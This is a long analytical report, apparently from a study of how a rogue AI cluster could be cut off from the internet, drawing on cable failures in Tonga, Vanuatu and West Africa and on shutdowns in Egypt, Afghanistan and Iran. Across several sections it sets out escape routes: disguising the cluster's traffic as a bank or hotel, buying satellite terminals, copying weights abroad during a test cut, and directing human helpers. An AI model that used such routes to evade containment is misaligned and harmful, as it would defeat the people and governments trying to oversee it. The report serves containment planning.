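The agents' writing would fit easily within the bandwidth of Tuvalu, Vanuatu or Niger. Loading full web pages would be impossible in Tuvalu and would use most of the bandwidth Vanuatu buys. In Niger, whether the agents could load them would depend on the carrier. Airtel had 140 Gbps of the national total, but Liptinfor, the smallest of the five operators, had 2.8 Gbps.

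Heavy use would also attract attention. Vanuatu's mobile customers downloaded 27,000 terabytes in 2025, an average of about 6.8 Gbps, and a cluster loading full pages would download four times as much as all of them together. Wholesale capacity on the country's cable cost an average of $39.88 per Mbps per month. At that rate, carrying only the agents' writing, at 160 Mbps, would cost about $6,400 a month, and loading full pages would cost over $1 million. A carrier would surely want to know who was buying that much capacity, whereas a buyer of 160 Mbps could pass for a hotel or a mid-sized company.

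Neither amount would be large enough for anyone abroad to notice. TeleGeography's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) puts the world's international internet bandwidth at 2,259 terabits per second. Even 27 Gbps is about one part in 85,000 of that.

A satellite terminal would have less bandwidth to spare, mainly for uploads. Starlink expects its fixed Priority plan to deliver 50 to 220 Mbps down and 10 to 30 Mbps up. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla Starlink a viable competitor for hybrid 5G NTN services* (2026) reports that Starlink's median upload speed was at least 20 Mbps in 22 American states in the second half of 2025, compared with none a year earlier.

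At 20 Mbps, one terminal could carry everything 12,500 agents write, so eight terminals could serve all 100,000 agents. Downloading at 220 Mbps, one terminal could supply 75,000 agents with a page of HTML every minute, but only 825 agents with a full page every minute. Sending Kimi K3 through one terminal would take a week.

Newer equipment relaxes these limits. Amazon's Leo Ultra, a terminal for business customers, is rated at up to 1 Gbps for downloads and 400 Mbps for uploads, according to GSMA's *Amazon Leo Rolls Out Gigabit-Capable 'Ultra' User Terminal, as Enterprise Preview Begins*. At full speed, one terminal could carry the text written by 250,000 agents and send Kimi K3 abroad in under nine hours. Satellites have also served as a fallback for whole countries, including Tonga.

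### When delay matters

Network delay slows an agent only when it has to wait for a reply before continuing. At 50 tokens per second, an agent takes ten seconds to write a 500-token e-mail, and the recipient may not answer until the next day. A round trip through a geostationary satellite takes two-thirds of a second, which makes no difference to e-mailing, posting online, hiring people or ordering a bank transfer.

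An agent often spends longer thinking than waiting for the network, even in tasks with many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the wait for a model's first token from the wait for the first token of its answer, because a reasoning model may think for a long time in between. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to do something on a foreign website and thinks for ten seconds before each, or 2,000 seconds in total. If each step needs one round trip, Starlink's delay of about 26 milliseconds adds 5 seconds to the job, while a geostationary satellite's delay of about 683 milliseconds adds 137 seconds, or 7 per cent.

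Satellite delay slows full page loads more, since some requests have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Browsers make many requests at once, so the wait is much shorter than the 48 seconds a geostationary link would add if a browser made 71 requests one after another. HTTP Archive still warns that a page with 50 small images can feel slower than a page with one image twice their total size. A rented server abroad also avoids this problem, because only one request and one reply then have to cross the satellite link.

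Delay can also slow a large file transfer if the sender keeps stopping to wait for confirmation that earlier data has arrived. A sender that allows only 64 kilobytes in transit at once can't exceed 0.77 Mbps over a geostationary link, however much capacity the link has. Modern software allows much more in transit, so this limit usually depends on the software's settings.

Live activities are harder to carry out over a link with a long delay. Someone steering a drone by its camera over a geostationary link sees each obstacle too late. A trading program on such a link would lose to competitors running beside the exchange. An AI could hand the fast part of such a job to a program on a foreign server and send it only occasional instructions. That wouldn't help with training one model across distant sites, which requires exchanging far more data than any other activity discussed here.

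### Traffic and harm

Bandwidth is a poor measure of harm. An instruction to move a million dollars and a message that nobody reads may each take up a kilobyte. A terminal uploading at 20 Mbps could send 1,250 two-kilobyte e-mails a second, or 108 million a day. The agents would run into spam filters, run out of accounts and struggle to find people who reply long before they sent that many, so halving the bandwidth might not reduce the damage at all.

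Very slow links could still be dangerous for the same reason. A connection of one kilobit per second, a twenty-thousandth of that upload speed, would take about 400 years to send Kimi K3, but it carries 10.8 megabytes a day, or about 2.7 million tokens. How much an AI could do with those tokens depends on the people, accounts and machines it can reach, which can't be calculated from bandwidth. But people in Myanmar's scam compounds and in North Korea have done serious harm over poor connections, and 2.7 million tokens a day is more than enough to direct helpers and programs abroad that do most of the work themselves.

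## Tonga, Vanuatu and West Africa: what still works when cables or landing stations fail

When cables or landing stations fail by accident, some people nearly always stay online, and a rogue cluster could use the same routes. But accidents are an imperfect guide to a deliberate cut. After an accident, everyone tries to bring the country back online, whereas someone isolating a rogue AI would try to block every alternative. On the other hand, Tonga had made almost no preparations when its cable broke in 2022, and an AI that expected a cut might have made several.

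### Tonga, January 2022

The Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano erupted on 15 January 2022, about 65 kilometres north of Tonga's capital. The geologist Mike Clare thinks rock and ash fell back into the sea and raced down the volcano's flanks, according to the journalist Samanth Subramanian's 2025 account of the outage. The flow destroyed about 90 kilometres of Tonga's only international cable, which runs to Fiji, and tore out about 105 kilometres of the domestic cable between the main island, Tongatapu, and Vava'u in the north. Internet traffic halved within 15 minutes and stopped about an hour after the eruption.

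Tonga's landing station survived. Engineers there sent pulses of light down the cable and used the reflections to locate the break 37 kilometres offshore, according to *When volcanoes go bang, submarine cables do … what?* (2022), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses. Tonga had no working satellite backup. Officials found an old satellite phone whose subscription had lapsed two years earlier, and the phone company reactivated it.

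The first satellite dishes were working after three or four days. Subramanian puts their capacity at 120 megabytes per second, though he probably means megabits. The government reserved that capacity for ministries and other essential work. Digicel, one of the two national carriers, borrowed a university's dish to run a basic mobile network at a tenth of its normal capacity, giving priority to calls and text messages, according to Light Reading's *Tonga faces a month without Internet in wake of eruption* (2022). The weather service got a steady link to watch the volcano, and other government departments were next, according to ITU's *Restoring connectivity in Tonga through collaborative disaster response* (2022).

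By 4 February the other carrier, Tonga Communications Corporation (TCC), had more than 250 Mbps by satellite. Its chief executive said it needed over 2,000 Mbps (Fonua, 2022, *Tonga starving for data as satellite capacity meets only 12.5% of demand*). TCC reconnected its fixed-line customers in batches, checking the remaining bandwidth before adding more. It allowed mobile data only from 5 p.m. to 5 a.m.

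A cluster of 100,000 agents would need 160 Mbps for its writing, nearly two-thirds of TCC's capacity. A carrier watching its customers so closely would surely have noticed. A cluster that kept to 16 Mbps might have been mistaken for a bank or an aid agency, but it would still have needed a place on the priority list.

People on Vava'u found ways to communicate without a carrier. A visiting sailor, Roy Neymen, used a satellite texting device on his yacht to send 1,600 messages for residents in two weeks. At 160 characters each, those messages would total 256 kilobytes, or about 64,000 tokens, which one AI agent could write in 21 minutes. Bank staff on Tongatapu copied customers' account details onto a thumb drive every morning and flew it to Vava'u. It returned each evening with the day's withdrawals and deposits. An AI's helpers could carry its instructions in the same way.

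Starlink donated 50 terminals about a month after the eruption, but it had to set up a ground station in Fiji before they could be used. Official service began shortly after the cable was working again, too late to help Tongatapu, and most of the terminals went to the outer islands. With today's laser links between satellites, a dish in Tonga would probably not have to wait for a nearby ground station.

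Tomé (2022), in *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage*, reported that the international cable came back on 22 February, after 38 days. The repair ship, the Reliance, was in Papua New Guinea when the cable broke and first had to fetch spare cable from Samoa, where the depot had only about 29 kilometres of the right kind. Other operators in the region helped, including New Caledonia's telecommunications company, which supplied 59 kilometres, according to Kang (2026) in *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair*, an independent report funded by the Australian government. In Tonga, the crew found that one piece of cable had moved 5 kilometres towards the volcano. They took 20 days to replace 92 kilometres. Nobody had enough spare cable for the domestic line, and Vava'u waited until August 2023 for broadband.

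Tonga's second international cable was completed in May 2026, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Strengthening Tonga's connectivity* (2026). This takes Tonga off the list of 13 countries with only one cable, leaving 12.

### Vanuatu and Honduras: power failures on land

Vanuatu's only international cable survived the magnitude 7.3 earthquake of 17 December 2024 but stopped carrying traffic. A fire at the landing station in Port Vila, the capital, had cut the power, according to the Lowy Institute's *Vanuatu's digital vulnerability*. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a network of aid organisations that restores communications after disasters, blamed "substantial damage" to the station. Digicel Vanuatu was also helping the cable's operator, Interchange, restore its data centre. Engineers therefore probably had more to repair than the power supply.

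Calls within Vanuatu kept working. By the next day, Digicel's customers could also call abroad by satellite, according to FBC News' *Connectivity restored for Digicel customers* (2024). *Vodafone ATH ensures connectivity amid earthquake recovery* (FBC News, 2024) reported the same day that Vodafone had restored basic messaging and some international calls.

Kang found that Pacific carriers typically buy satellite backup for 10 to 15 per cent of their traffic, which is enough for banks, airlines and government services. TCC's 12.5 per cent falls within that range, though TCC had to assemble it after the eruption. A tenth of what Vanuatu's mobile customers downloaded in 2025 would be 680 Mbps, over four times what the agents' writing requires. That figure is probably too high for the first days after the earthquake, when Vodafone could offer only basic messaging and a few calls. According to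 The Maritime Executive, geostationary capacity usually goes to critical services, and carriers drop social media and entertainment during major outages. A cluster would again have had to disguise its traffic as something more important.

Traffic returned to normal for Digicel and Vodafone on 25 December and for Wantok, another carrier, a day later, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Pacific Vanuatu Earthquake SitRep #3* (2024). The Lowy Institute says the restoration came ten days after the earthquake. By either account, it took about a quarter as long as the repair in Tonga, largely because the damage was on land and nobody had to wait for a repair ship.

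In September 2026, a power failure at one interconnection facility in Honduras, a building where carriers join their networks, cut national internet traffic by 63 per cent. The national figure doesn't show how the loss affected individual customers. Some may have lost their connection completely while others noticed nothing, depending on whether their carrier had a route that avoided the building. A rogue cluster that paid two carriers for separate connections could still have gone offline if both ran through that facility.

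Deliberately switching off the landing station in Port Vila would be quick to undo, but it would disconnect nearly everyone in Vanuatu, while an AI cluster with its own satellite dish would stay online.

### West Africa, March 2024

At about 05:00 UTC on 14 March 2024, internet traffic began to fall across West and Central Africa and in South Africa, according to *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries* (Tomé and Belson, 2024). Four cables, WACS, MainOne, ACE and SAT-3, had failed off Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. Together they supplied most of West Africa's connectivity, according to *Four West African Submarine Cables Damaged* (Africa Bandwidth Maps, 2024).

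The company that runs MainOne blamed a landslide or an earthquake for the break in its cable. African Business' *Severed internet cables highlight Africa's vulnerability* (2024) reported that the company ruled out human activity because the cable lay 3 kilometres deep at the break. This is plausible, since anchors and fishing gear do most of their damage in water less than 200 metres deep.

Sources disagree on how many countries the failure affected. Tomé and Belson found disruption in 13, while Africa Bandwidth Maps counted 12 with nationwide outages. CircleID's *Massive African Internet Outage and the Fragility of Undersea Cables* (2024) counted eight with outages and named Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia and Benin as the most affected. Ghana, Nigeria and Cameroon also had problems, and South Africa was less affected.

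The table compares five of the affected countries. The routes come mostly from the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024), and Liberia's cable count comes from Munga.

| Country | Cables | Failed | Known routes left | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Liberia | 1 | 1 | None | Among the worst hit |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 5 | 4 | One cable, land link to Burkina Faso | Among the worst hit |
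| Benin | 3 | 2 | One cable, land links to Togo and Burkina Faso | Among the worst hit, later restored through Togo |
| Cameroon | 4 | 2 | Two cables | Less affected |
| Burkina Faso | 0 | – | Land links to six neighbours | Disrupted |

Côte d'Ivoire had more cables than Cameroon but fared worse, because four of its five cables failed off the same stretch of coast. Liberia had no backup. Benin could send traffic overland to Togo, where Google's undamaged Equiano cable comes ashore, and Ghana used the same route. The cable operator SEACOM moved its WACS customers to Equiano, according to TRT Afrika's *Major internet outage hits West and Central Africa* (2024).

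Burkina Faso was affected despite its land links, probably because five of the six neighbours they lead to were also on the Internet Society's list of affected countries. One of the five was Togo, which had some disruption even though the Equiano cable lands on its coast. The Internet Society found that disruptions were less severe in countries whose networks could buy from several carriers.

Even a badly hit country might have had far more bandwidth left than a cluster needs. If Niger, one of the 13 affected countries, lost 95 per cent of the bandwidth it had at the end of 2024, it would still have about 10 Gbps, more than 60 times what the agents need for their writing. Millions of people would be competing for that bandwidth, but congestion bad enough to ruin video calls would only delay e-mail.

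Carriers restored capacity in stages by moving traffic to other cables. They couldn't wait for repairs because the first ship arrived only after three weeks, according to Munga.

### How much connectivity is usually left

In all these countries, some connectivity survived or came back long before the repair. Tonga came closest to complete isolation in the first few days after the eruption, when only a few satellite phones and some diplomats' own equipment could reach the outside world, and the ash cloud interfered even with those. From 20 to 23 January, ITU's map of working connections still showed only one data point in Tonga, compared with about 150 per day before the eruption, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #2* (2022). A week later, the satellite service was overloaded and the outer islands still had severe gaps (*ETC Situation Report #3*,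 2022).

Tonga's isolation owed much to a payment dispute and a regulatory ban. An anchor had already broken the cable in 2019, and that April the government signed a 15-year, $5.76 million deal for satellite backup with Kacific, a Singapore-based company. The government then tried to close the state-owned company involved, apparently to avoid paying, and the dispute went to court, according to Capacity Media's *Dispute over $5.7m impedes moves to re-connect Tonga to the world*. The regulator also banned Kacific's services. When it lifted the ban after the eruption, Kacific said it could supply over 1 Gbps, according to Advanced Television's *Tonga licenses Kacific for satellite services*. That is half of what TCC said the country needed and over six times what the agents' writing requires.

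A rogue cluster that already had a dish and a paid subscription could have been back online as soon as the ash had cleared enough for a signal, but only if a company was willing to serve it. In 2024 the Tongan government ordered Starlink to suspend service until it had a full licence. When another earthquake broke the domestic cable that summer, Vava'u lost internet access again. A host government can therefore sometimes cut off satellite access by ordering the company to stop service, provided the company obeys.

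Backup routes can also hide how close a place is to losing its connection. The Shetland Islands, north of mainland Scotland, lost one of their two cables in 2022 and stayed online. When the other failed five days later, they were cut off for three days. Taiwan's Matsu Islands lost both cables within days in 2023. They then added microwave links and tested low-orbit satellites, and cable faults in 2025 caused less disruption, according to Kang. If someone tried to isolate a cluster, cutting the first link might have no visible effect, as in Shetland, and the cluster could move its work abroad before the next cut.

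WACS failed again on 29 October 2026, between the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congo Telecom used backup routes to stay connected until the cable returned to service on 16 November, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs*. In 2020, Franken and colleagues had listed the Republic of the Congo with one cable and no terrestrial link. Congo Telecom either gained a route after that or already had one they had not counted, such as a satellite link.

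### Why repairs take weeks

In Oceania (Australia, New Zealand and the South Pacific), restoring a broken cable usually takes two to four weeks. The repair itself takes only five to seven days in good conditions, according to Kang. Most of the remaining time goes on getting a permit, collecting spares and reaching the break. One ship, the Lodbrog, covers nearly the whole region, so if two cables break at once, one repair has to wait. The ship is based in Fiji and takes about eight days to sail to Sydney.

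More repair ships help only up to a point. In 2006, earthquakes off Taiwan damaged nine cable systems, and 11 ships still needed 49 days to repair them. Getting a permit can also take longer than sailing to the damaged cable. Indonesia requires an Indonesian ship and crew for repairs in its waters, and in a recent case the paperwork added six to seven weeks.

Munga estimates that repairing the four West African cables cost about $8 million, while the outage cost Nigeria over $590 million in four days. Nigeria had reason to pay for a faster repair, but only three repair ships serve the whole continent and only one is based there. In the Pacific, most cable owners in the region's main repair agreement spend between a quarter and half of their annual operating costs on maintenance. Ship owners can also earn about four times as much per day by laying new cable as by repairing old cable in the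 region.

Spare cable can matter more than any of these. Making more takes six to nine months, which was a large part of why Vava'u waited 18 months for repairs. Vanuatu needed neither a ship nor any cable.

These delays mean that a cable someone cut on purpose could stay broken for weeks without further effort. Kang warns that a foreign government could forbid its repair companies to serve a particular country, which might prolong the outage. But cutting cables would be a bad way to contain an AI, even apart from the laws against damaging them. During Tonga's outage, cash machines stopped working because banks couldn't check balances, and Tongans abroad couldn't send home the money that made up 44 per cent of the country's GDP. Nobody could repair a cut at sea the same day if it turned out to be a mistake.

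## Egypt in 2011 and Afghanistan in 2025: nationwide shutdowns by order

At least one internet shutdown was in force somewhere every day of 2025. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year, compared with 304 in 2024, in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now. Just over half of the 2025 shutdowns were in Myanmar and India.

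The increase from 2024 to 2025 is too small to mean much. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier, 2025) gave Access Now's figure for 2024 as 296. The group has since found eight more shutdowns for that year, almost as many as the apparent increase.

The total also depends on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now includes blocks on single services such as Telegram, and it counts each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the government cuts access to stop cheating. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 therefore cover 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam-related shutdowns worldwide for 2025, while Access Now counts 11.

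Most shutdowns are partial or brief. In the Internet Society's data, 56 per cent affected only one region of a country. Of the national shutdowns, 83 per cent lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. This is weak evidence that governments can't sustain longer ones, because many of the short shutdowns were imposed for exams and ended when the exams did.

Egypt's shutdown in 2011 and Afghanistan's in 2025 each lasted more than a day, and both governments tried to disconnect nearly everyone. The two shutdowns are therefore a fair guide to what would happen if a government disconnected its whole country to contain a rogue cluster.

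### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. Two days later his government ordered a complete internet shutdown. Egypt had 23 million internet users, but four large providers served most of them. Nearly all the submarine cable circuits ran to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which was the state carrier's main connection facility.

*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the shutdown from archived BGP records. At 20:00 UTC on 27 January, networks abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. The first 15 routes disappeared at 20:24, and 236 were gone by 22:12, shortly after midnight in Cairo. Roughly 2,500 more disappeared in the next 20 minutes. At 23:30 only 176 remained.

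*Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), a post written that night for the monitoring company Renesys, described about 3,500 routes vanishing almost simultaneously at 22:34. The archived records show a slower sequence, which fits an order that several companies each carried out on their own routers. But Dainotti and colleagues warn that the timings aren't enough to work out who decided what, or when. Nobody seems to have touched the cables themselves. Cowie noted that the fibre routes crossing Egypt between Europe and Asia were still working, so the government could disconnect its own citizens without disconnecting anyone else.

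One provider, Noor, initially kept all 83 of its routes. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, and observers guessed that the government had spared it for their sake. Noor's routes disappeared at 20:46 UTC on 31 January, almost four days after the others. Eubanks (2011) told other network engineers in *Connectivity status for Egypt* that the stock exchange seemed to have gone offline too. A rogue cluster connected through Noor would have had those extra days to copy itself abroad.

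The shutdown also had smaller gaps. The state carrier left some routes up through foreign carriers, and on 1 February addresses in at least three of its blocks answered test packets from Italy. All IPv6 routes stayed up too. Dainotti and colleagues think this was probably an oversight, since hardly anyone used IPv6 at the time.

They also found that some networks could still send data out after losing their routes. Their evidence came from the University of California San Diego's "network telescope", a large range of mostly unused addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so most of what arrives comes from attacks, faulty software or infected computers that pick targets at random. During the shutdown, the telescope kept receiving packets from Egyptian PCs that appeared to have the Conficker worm. Some of these PCs were on networks that still had routes, but others apparently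 were not.

Other infected PCs in Egypt belonged to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that follow instructions from a controller. On 31 January thousands of the botnet's machines around the world began scanning the internet together, but the Egyptian ones joined in only after the country's routes returned, apparently because they had lost contact with their controller. The worm, which needed no instructions from abroad, kept running during the shutdown. These infections are a closer parallel to a rogue AI than the shutdown's effect on people, because they involve software acting without its owners' knowledge. However, a rogue cluster would more likely be giving instructions than receiving them. If its packets could still leave the country, programs abroad might have kept following its instructions, provided they didn't need to send anything back.

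The first routes returned at 09:29 UTC on 2 February, and over 2,500 were back within 27 minutes. The shutdown had lasted almost five and a half days without stopping the protests. Dainotti and colleagues suggest the shutdown may have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

### What the Egyptian shutdown cost

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, estimated that Egypt's internet shutdown cost $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD also expected Egypt to have more difficulty attracting foreign companies afterwards.

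The $90 million is a minimum because it covers only lost revenue from telecommunications and internet services and leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres, according to CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*. Deloitte's *Economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* estimates that a highly connected country loses $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, Egypt's population of about 80 million would mean a loss of $189 million a day, over ten times the OECD's daily figure. Egypt wasn't highly connected in 2011, so its real loss was probably between the two. A country of that size today would probably be closer to Deloitte's estimate.

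Only part of this falls on the government, because it owns Telecom Egypt and taxes the other companies. In May 2011 an Egyptian court also fined Mubarak and former officials more than $90 million for the shutdown, according to a news report that Eubanks (2011) passed on to other engineers in *$ 90 million fine for cutting Internet services*.

### Afghanistan, September 2025

The Taliban first restricted the internet province by province. On 15 September 2025 traffic dropped in the northern province of Balkh after the government banned fibre-optic connections there to "prevent immorality". The bans spread to Takhar, Kandahar, Baghlan and others over the next few days and may have reached 15 provinces. Madory (2025), who wrote *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”* for the monitoring company Kentik, thinks the real target was online classes for women and girls, whom the Taliban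 had already barred from secondary schools and universities.

The bans varied from place to place. In Herat, traffic fell by about half from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m. for several nights. In Kandahar, the authorities soon reconnected banks, customs offices and the national identity card office through private point-to-point lines, according to a press report cited in Belson's (2025) analysis for Cloudflare, *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*.

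On 17 September, almost two weeks before the shutdown spread to the rest of the country, Afghanistan International's *Taliban Leader’s Internet Shutdown Order Deemed Final* (2025) quoted sources who said that the Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had decided to cut fibre internet nationwide and would not discuss it.

The national shutdown began on 29 September. The table combines Belson's and Madory's measurements with those in *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

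| UTC | Kabul time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 to 11:30 | 15:30 to 16:00 | Fixed-line connections fail, but mobile internet keeps working |
| Just before 12:00 | Just before 16:30 | Fixed lines recover |
| 12:30 to 12:38 | 17:00 to 17:08 | The nationwide shutdown begins |
| About 12:50 | About 17:20 | Announced blocks of 256 addresses have fallen from 604 to 197 |
| Just after 13:00 | Just after 17:30 | Traffic from Afghan Wireless, a mobile carrier, approaches zero |
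| About 14:20 | About 18:50 | The main withdrawal of routes is over |
| End of the day | – | Eight blocks remain |

The first and third rows give ranges because the sources disagree slightly. IODA put the start of the first cut at 11:00 and Belson at 11:30. Madory timed the main shutdown eight minutes later than IODA and Belson did.

The first cut may have been a test or a false start. Fixed lines then worked again for about half an hour, so the cut would have been a useful warning to an AI that wanted to escape. In that time, a site with a 10 Gbps connection could have sent a full copy of Kimi K3 abroad. Few Afghan sites, if any, would have had a connection that fast, but a host government elsewhere would do well not to test its shutdown in advance.

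The eight remaining blocks contain 2,048 addresses, about 1.3 per cent of those Afghanistan had announced that morning. For the public, this was a complete shutdown, but a whole data centre can share one address. Five of the blocks were reachable through Pakistan Telecom and belonged to Afghan Wireless, which was still carrying a very small amount of traffic at midnight UTC. Two smaller networks announced the other three through an American company. People outside Afghanistan could therefore have closed all the remaining routes.

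### Why the telephones stopped too

The Taliban had presented the earlier bans as measures against fibre internet, but on 29 September people lost phone service as well. A mobile phone uses radio only as far as the nearest tower, which passes the call to the carrier's network, often over the same long-distance fibre that carries internet traffic. IODA notes that much of Afghanistan's broadband runs through a few fibre backbones, so disabling them affects far more than home internet connections.

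Residents said some mobile data worked briefly before the towers stopped altogether, according to another press report that Belson cites. This could mean the towers had lost their fibre links. The government may also have told the mobile carriers to switch off. Sources told Afghanistan International that Akhundzada's circle had planned to cut fibre first and then impose strict limits on mobile internet.

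Belson's data showed mobile traffic collapsing on the evening of 29 September, and Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025) also reported that both fibre and mobile internet were down. IODA's article states that the Taliban had left mobile data working, which was true of the provincial bans but not of that evening.

Journalists could not make local or international calls. Airlines cancelled flights to and from Kabul. RAWA News' *Afghanistan’s cellphone, internet services down after Taliban ordered cut* (2025), which reproduces a Reuters story, reported disruption to financial services. Indrika Ratwatte, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in the country, said the shutdown was interfering with the delivery of critical aid. A university lecturer told Human Rights Watch that only nine of the lecturer's 28 online students could join a class that day.

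The Taliban had also disconnected itself. According to Afghanistan International, the shutdown paralysed public services and the movement's own offices.

### Two days later

Afghanistan came back online at about 11:45 UTC on 1 October, according to Cloudflare, 47 hours after the main cut. There had been rumours that the shutdown might last a month and that only slow 2G mobile service would return, but Akhundzada's ministers overruled him.

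They had first tried to persuade Akhundzada. Before the shutdown began, several travelled to Kandahar, where he lives, to warn him about the economic damage. On 30 September, with the country offline, Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025) reported that the interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, had returned from another visit without getting the ban lifted.

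Haqqani, Abdul Ghani Baradar (a deputy prime minister) and the ministers of defence and communications then went to the prime minister, Hasan Akhund. They argued that a long shutdown would cripple the banks and essential state services, according to a BBC investigation summarised in Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026). Akhund ordered the connection restored. Geo News (2026), also drawing on the BBC, adds a second motive, that the shutdown threatened officials' privileges and sources of money.

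The BBC's account rests largely on anonymous insiders, and the Taliban never confirmed it. The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) records that a Taliban spokesperson denied a report blaming infrastructure repairs, while another official told the media that the prime minister had ordered the restoration. On 6 October the chief spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said he couldn't comment because the ministry of telecommunications had told him nothing. The BBC's account still seems the most likely because it explains why the connection returned so soon after an order that everyone had described as final, and because Afghanistan International had reported the ministers' objections before the reversal.

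It is less clear why Egypt's government ended its shutdown. The shutdown had failed to stop the protests and was costing at least $18 million a day, but no minister seems to have forced the decision in the same way.

### If only one site were dangerous

Afghanistan's government cut almost all of the country's internet access in less than two hours, despite having little technical capacity. Experts told Afghanistan International that filtering the internet would have required equipment, engineers and money that the Taliban didn't have. A poor government whose country hosted a rogue cluster could therefore probably disconnect the country if someone warned it about the cluster.

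It would have more difficulty keeping the country disconnected. A government that can't filter traffic can't easily keep its banks and airports online during a shutdown, so the damage and the pressure to restore service grow quickly. The private lines in Kandahar were a crude way to protect a few offices. Whitelisting, which Iran has used nationwide, reduces the damage much further.

A nationwide shutdown makes most sense when a government knows that a rogue cluster is somewhere in the country but doesn't know where. A shutdown as long as Afghanistan's, which lasted 47 hours, would give the government time to search. A cluster that draws 10 megawatts is hard to hide from the electricity company, unless it has its own generators. But if the shutdown also stops the telephones, as it did in Afghanistan, the people searching can't easily call each other or the electricity company, so the government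 would need to have radios or satellite phones ready. If the government ended the shutdown before finding the cluster, the AI would be back online and alerted to the search.

Once the government knows the address, it can disconnect or switch off that one site, and the Afghan ministers' objections wouldn't apply. If it has only a rough location, it could cut off the surrounding region. Regional shutdowns have lasted about 819 days in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and over 550 days in Jammu and Kashmir. The Internet Society thinks governments keep regional shutdowns going longer than national ones because they do less economic and political damage. They still do terrible harm to the people who live there, and the Ethiopian and Indian governments were each in conflict with part of the region's population.

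Officials might also resist for reasons other than cost. The warning about a rogue cluster might come from a foreign government they distrust, and the AI would have a strong motive to dispute it. A data centre also pays for electricity and may pay officials. After two days of losses, the Taliban's ministers defied a leader who rarely tolerates dissent. Officials who profited from a data centre might likewise refuse to close it, even if closing it cost the rest of the country nothing.

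Foreign governments would also struggle to check whether the host had done what it promised. Monitoring companies noticed the Afghan shutdown within minutes because a whole country's routes disappeared. The Internet Society finds very local shutdowns much harder to confirm, and officials often don't help. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 per cent of protest-related shutdowns in 2025. When Cameroon went offline that October, carriers blamed a fault at a landing station, while activists accused the government of a deliberate shutdown. A host government could use the same uncertainty to claim it had disconnected a site that was still online. Foreign governments would want their own evidence, such as a foreign carrier's record of the site's traffic.

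Satellite links got round the Afghan shutdown too. Afghanistan International spoke to its sources through Starlink while the rest of the country was offline. Governments are trying to block such links. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at low-orbit satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. Libya may have done the same when it cut its internet several times in February and March 2011. Dainotti and colleagues found that traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers collapsed at the same time as the state carrier's, although the provider's routes stayed up. They suspect that the government jammed the signal, but a tiny amount of the satellite traffic still got through.

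## Iran from 2019 to 2026: a shutdown with exceptions

The Taliban cut off nearly everyone in Afghanistan because they lacked the equipment to let some traffic through, which Iran has spent over a decade building. In 2026 the Iranian government kept most of its 90 million people off the global internet for nearly three months while officials, state media and some companies stayed online. Whether such a shutdown would contain a rogue cluster depends on who is exempt.

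### The gateway and the domestic network

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A smaller gateway belongs to the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM), which set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) notes that IPM's connection is technically independent of TIC's, though the government censors both. Most other Iranian networks get their foreign connections from TIC, so the government can cut off hundreds of them with one order to TIC.

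The National Information Network makes that order less disruptive by keeping services inside Iran running without outside connections. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it from servers inside the country in 2012. They found that Iranian carriers were exchanging traffic for addresses beginning with 10, which are meant for private networks and which routers on the public internet ignore. Only computers inside Iran could reach the machines at these addresses.

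### From withdrawn routes to discarded traffic

The shutdown of November 2019 began on the evening of the 16th, during protests over fuel prices. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 85 per cent of Iran's address blocks were still visible from abroad on 17 November. The share fell to 62.3 per cent on 20 November and 54.7 per cent on 21 November, as about 440 blocks disappeared. Most of the route withdrawals therefore came after Iranians had lost access, so carriers were probably discarding traffic too. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* calls route withdrawal the main method, but also found that carriers disconnected at different times and in different ways.

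In September 2022, during protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody, the government cut only mobile networks, and only at night. IODA's continuous record shows a small nightly dip in announced blocks. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no drop that year, but they took their samples at about 3.30 a.m. Iranian time, outside the hours of the cuts. The evidence that Iran had stopped withdrawing routes is therefore weaker for 2022 than for later years.

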